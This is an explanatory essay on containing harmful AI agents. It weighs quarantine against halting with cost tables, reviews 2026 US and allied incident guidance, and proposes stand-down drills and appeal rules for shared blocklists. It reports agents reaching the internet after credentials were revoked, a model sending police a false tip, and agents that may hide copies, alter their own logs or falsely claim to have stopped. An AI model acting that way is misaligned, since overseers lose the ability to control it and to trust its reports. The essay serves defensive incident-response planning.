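A payment service or registry can refuse an agent within minutes without permission, while a halt may have to wait until someone finds the machine and obtains the right to stop it. Responders can usually attempt both quarantine and halting, but they still have to decide which to start first and how much evidence to require. Those decisions depend partly on what happens if they are wrong.

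### What can go wrong

A mistaken quarantine is usually easy to reverse. If a payment service blocks an honest bakery's agent, it can reopen the account the next day, and the bakery loses a day's orders.

But a quarantine can also backfire against a guilty agent. Participants who block the agent no longer see what it does, and it may move to people who tolerate it, as the banned Reddit communities moved to their own websites. Cutting off the agent may even set off an attack. The 2012 revision of the incident-handling guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. If responders disconnect the infected computer, the contact fails, which may trigger the program to overwrite or encrypt the whole disk.

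*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current revision, no longer explains how to carry out a response, because the details change too often and vary too much between organizations. Cutting off an agent can still be dangerous, because its operator could have instructed it to publish stolen files if it ever loses its account.

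A quarantine may also cut off too little. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted more work on revoking agents' credentials and on containment based on what each agent has permission to do.

A halt can destroy evidence, because cutting a machine's power erases its working memory. For an agent, that memory might include its keys or a list of its other copies, which responders would need to complete the halt. *Containment actions*, a set of online course notes, describes a customer who shut down a compromised system before investigators arrived and lost all the evidence in memory and some on the disk. In another case in the notes, intruders had planted malware that would destroy the system,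 and an immediate shutdown kept it from running. The notes are a weak source, but they illustrate why no fixed rule about cutting power is safe.

A host can sometimes avoid this dilemma. If the agent runs on a virtual machine, the host can often pause it and copy its memory. While the machine is paused, nothing on it can run, including code meant to react to lost contact. (Copies elsewhere could still react to its silence.)

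Halting also interrupts useful work. It can leave a software migration half-finished or a customer request unanswered, the security company Check Point says in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish trade article. The company warns that users will try to get around controls that interrupt them too readily. It would stop a hijacked agent at once, but would steer an overzealous one back to its task by blocking the dangerous step and suggesting a safe one. It reports good results from its own experiments. But steering requires control over what the agent does, so the bakery couldn't use it on a stranger's selling agent.

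The damage can be wider when other services rely on the agent or its model. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that responders who can't see how far an incident extends may suspend a whole system unnecessarily.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that an agent does $10,000 of harm an hour and would continue for 30 days, or 720 hours. A quarantine takes 1 hour to arrange and leaves 10 percent of the harm. A halt takes 48 hours and ends all of it. (The figures are invented, and the comparison leaves out the cost of the response itself.)

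| Response | Calculation | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 720 × $10,000 | $7,200,000 |
| Quarantine alone | $10,000 + 719 × $1,000 | $729,000 |
| Halt alone | 48 × $10,000 | $480,000 |
| Both, started together | $10,000 + 47 × $1,000 | $57,000 |

The quarantine is much faster, but over a month its small hourly leak adds up to more than two days of unrestrained harm. To find where the two are equal, let r be the share of the harm that continues under quarantine:

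$10,000 + 719 × $10,000 × r = $480,000, so r = 6.5 percent

Quarantine alone is better only if it lets through less than about 6.5 percent of the harm. If the harm would have ended after a week anyway, the threshold would be about 28 percent, because the remaining harm would have less time to add up.

Doing both costs far less than either alone, because the quarantine limits the harm while responders arrange the halt.

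So far we have assumed that the halt always works. Now suppose it succeeds with probability p, and that if it fails, the harm continues for the rest of the month.

| Chance that the halt works | Halt alone | Both | Quarantine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $480,000 | $57,000 | $729,000 |
| 90% | $1,152,000 | $124,200 | $729,000 |
| 50% | $3,840,000 | $393,000 | $729,000 |
| 10% | $6,528,000 | $661,800 | $729,000 |

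A halt alone now beats a quarantine alone only if it has at least a 96 percent chance of working, which is hard to achieve when the agent may have copies. But adding an attempted halt to a quarantine reduces the expected harm by $672,000 × p, where p is the chance that the halt works. Even a 10 percent chance reduces it by $67,200.

The argument for starting the quarantine first could fail if it warns the operator, who then moves the agent before anyone can stop it. Suppose that a surprise halt has a 90 percent chance of success. If responders wait for it and begin the quarantine only after a failure, the expected harm is

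48 × $10,000 + 0.1 × ($10,000 + 671 × $1,000) = $548,100

If responders start with the quarantine, the expected harm is $729,000 − $672,000 × p, where p is the chance that the halt still succeeds after the warning. This equals the expected harm of waiting when p is about 27 percent, so waiting is better only if the warning cuts the chance of a successful halt from 90 percent to below 27 percent.

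But if 80 percent of the harm continues despite the quarantine, the same calculation gives a threshold of 88 percent, so almost any loss of surprise would justify waiting. Responders should therefore worry that a quarantine will warn the operator mainly when refusals would hardly reduce the harm.

### What official guidance says about order

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (the National Security Agency) published a guide to incidents in which agents do things nobody told them to do. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term the Trump administration prefers.

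The order in which the agencies number their practices is a poor reason to let an agent go on doing harm. In the response stage, collecting evidence is practice 5 and shutting down the unwanted activity is practice 6, and *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) presents them as a sequence, with evidence first and "then" the shutdown. But the agencies want organizations to apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, and *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian press report, likewise describes the stages as one system without priorities.

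Practice 6 also seems to favor acting quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that it recommends automatically shutting down affected runs, pausing similar agents, and revoking any credentials the agents have accessed. An automatic shutdown happens before anyone can investigate, so the organization has to record the evidence beforehand, in logs that the agent can't alter. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the guide calls for shutdown policies that cover failed controls and monitors that stop working, even without proof of harm.

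Few companies seem ready to act this fast. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* cites a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals in which 11 percent said they automatically block an agent that exceeds its task. Another 38 percent wait for a person to approve the action, and 24 percent only log it.

Under Practice 7, the organization should rebuild from clean copies and check that its monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. It can also replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. This practice addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July, when it revoked its agents' credentials and resumed testing, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

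The guide supports an operator halting the agent first and proving it is contained before a restart. This makes sense for someone who controls the machines, but most participants in a decentralized network do not control them. The guide is written mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Its definition of a "control incident" also excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do, so the fraudulent flour seller would not count if its operator had planned the fraud.

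In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticizes the guide for neglecting victims. He notes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. His company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the delays support his point. Operators may take months to report a problem, so victims need to begin a quarantine on their own evidence.

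Six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published an earlier guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, in spring 2026. TinyFish quotes its advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until methods of testing agents mature. The recommendations that NSA (2026) and CISA (2026) highlight are mostly about what to do before an incident, such as introducing agents gradually and denying them broad access to sensitive systems. They favour reversible responses, and a quarantine is generally easier to undo than a seizure, but they don't settle which to use first.

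CISA also advises operators of essential services, such as water and power, to plan for disconnecting from other networks during an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that operators should be able to work in isolation for weeks or months. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, objects that intruders have often got in well before anyone disconnects. An agent already inside the isolated network could keep operating there, so the operator would need to halt it as well.

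### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire proposes a stand-down drill that lets an organization find out in advance whether it can stop its own agents. The organization orders the agents to stop, then checks whether they have lost access and ceased activity. The article argues that agents should have no access to an organization's systems until they pass the drill.

Both checks are necessary because an agent can pass either one and fail the other. An agent's claim that it has stopped doesn't prove that it would pass either check.

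A thorough drill might begin by giving a team of agents and sub-agents a long, harmless task. After ordering them to stop, testers would try each credential from another machine and look for running processes, scheduled tasks and requests to the model. They would check again the next day in case something had restarted. The evidence should come from the systems the agents use, because an agent with enough access could alter its own logs.

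The testers should also measure how many hours pass before the last service refuses the agent and how many before its last process ends. These measurements would replace the invented 1 and 48 in the cost comparison. For similar reasons, CISA urges infrastructure operators to test their isolation plans on the whole system. "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work", one of its experts says in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*.

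Participants in a decentralized network could rehearse a quarantine, even though nobody can make a stranger's agent take part. They could register a harmless test agent, revoke its credential without warning, and count how many services still accept it an hour and a day later. They could then measure what share of services comply instead of guessing. To prepare for a halt, they could at least check whether the main hosts answer emergency requests at night.

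### Who decides, and on what evidence?

The bakery needs nobody's approval to stop buying from a seller it distrusts. Authority comes into dispute when one participant's judgement causes many others to refuse the seller too, through a shared blocklist or a revoked credential. Halting raises a similar dispute. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's own head of IT should halt an AI that is part of software the customer has bought.

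Speed is the main argument for sharing blocks. In the cost comparison, each hour of delay in starting the quarantine adds $9,000 of harm. A small shop also can't investigate every agent that contacts it, so it benefits from what a payment service or another victim has already learned.

But a shared list spreads mistakes as quickly as warnings. *Beyond the Prompt*, from the data company Snowflake, describes a test of the company's own system for detecting dangerous agent activity. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, confirmed 21, and found that 561 were authorized work, much of it security checks and troubleshooting. Most of the rest needed more context. Snowflake sensibly did this review before letting the system block anything.

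At that rate, about 27 innocent sessions are flagged for each guilty one. Blocking every flagged session is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in one guilty case is more than 27 times the cost to each innocent operator. In the cost comparison, a quarantine during the wait for a halt prevents $423,000 of harm, so it would be justified if a wrongful block cost less than about $15,700. If the agent would only have taken $500 from one buyer, the limit falls to about $19. A brief hold on a payment might cost less than that, but a week without customers would cost more. Responders therefore need better evidence than a single alarm for minor harms, such as a person's review or a test purchase.

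A lawsuit over a shared email blocklist shows how hard it can be to settle whether a listing was fair. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, listed e360 Insight, an Illinois marketing company, as a spammer. The company denied this and sued in 2006. Spamhaus argued that American courts had no authority over it and stopped defending the case, so the court ordered it to pay about $11.7 million by default. An appeals court threw out that sum in 2007. The lower court then awarded $27,002, which the appeals court reduced to $3 in *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2011) because the company had failed to prove its losses.

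After five years, no court had decided whether e360 was a spammer. If it was innocent, a ruling would have come too late to help. But if Spamhaus had needed a court's approval for each listing, spammers could have kept sending spam for years while they contested the listings in court.

The programmer Carlos Fenollosa gave up running his own mail server in 2022, after 23 years. He argued that the large email companies block whole ranges of addresses, so a small server's mail fails to arrive however well its owner behaves. People then have little choice but to use one of the large companies. A blocklist for agents could have the same effect if it treated every agent on a cheap host as suspect. The harm would be greater if the companies running the list also sold agents, because they would be judging their competitors.

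These objections mostly apply to blocks that are broad, permanent or impossible to challenge, but a fast block can be narrow, temporary and open to appeal. A participant could immediately share a warning with its evidence, and the resulting block could expire after, say, 72 hours unless somebody independent confirmed it. The block should name a particular agent or operator where possible. The accused operator should see the evidence, and people other than those who listed the agent should decide the appeal. This design's weakness is that harmful agents regain access whenever reviewers fall behind, so whoever runs the list has to pay for enough reviewers.

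A forced halt needs stronger authority than a quarantine because it can destroy property and interrupt services for people who had no part in the harm. A host can usually rely on its contract with the customer. Police normally need a court's permission, which the FBI obtained before it removed PlugX. If the agent's next act could be catastrophic, there may be no time for a full hearing, and the host or a court may have to act on less evidence and review the decision afterwards.

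### A short procedure, applied to three agents

The following order should work for most harmful agents:

1. Work out what the harm needs and who could refuse it. If nobody can, or the next act could be catastrophic, seek a halt immediately.
2. Otherwise, everyone who can withhold a necessary input does so at once, unless there is specific evidence that lost contact will cause worse damage or ruin an imminent halt.
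3. While the quarantine takes effect, save the evidence and ask the operator, the host or the police for a halt, if the remaining harm justifies one.
4. Keep the quarantine until somebody has checked that no copies are running and the operator has fixed the cause, or until a reviewer clears the agent.

Responders should quarantine the fraudulent flour seller first. Its buyers have receipts, and an investigator can place a test order, so good evidence is easy to get. Because a late delivery isn't fraud, the payment services should at first hold the seller's money, so that they can release it if the flour arrives. The registry can delist the seller, and somebody can write to its host. If the quarantine leaves only a few dollars of harm a day, a police raid is unnecessary, but one may eventually be justified if the seller keeps returning under new names.

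Suppose an agent on a rented server has broken into a hospital's computers. The hospital should block the agent's connections and replace the stolen credentials without waiting for anyone. If it can protect its backups within moments, it should do that first, in case the agent has left code on the hospital's machines that reacts to lost contact. At the same time, the hospital should ask the host for an emergency halt. The host can pause the server, copy its memory and keep it paused. This stops that copy of the agent and preserves evidence that may show whether there are others. The host should not delete anything, because the server's customer may also be a victim whose machine the agent has taken over.

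The third agent runs on its operator's own computer and is designing a dangerous pathogen with an open-weight model. Refusing to deal with the agent can't stop the design work, and putting it on a public blocklist would only warn the operator. If the operator is a laboratory that doesn't realize what its system is doing, a phone call may be enough. If the operator intends the harm, the police need to seize the computer without notice, along with any other devices that may hold the files. Meanwhile, responders should confidentially warn companies that sell the necessary biological materials, because if the design has already left the computer, those companies' refusal to sell may be the last chance to prevent anyone from making the pathogen.
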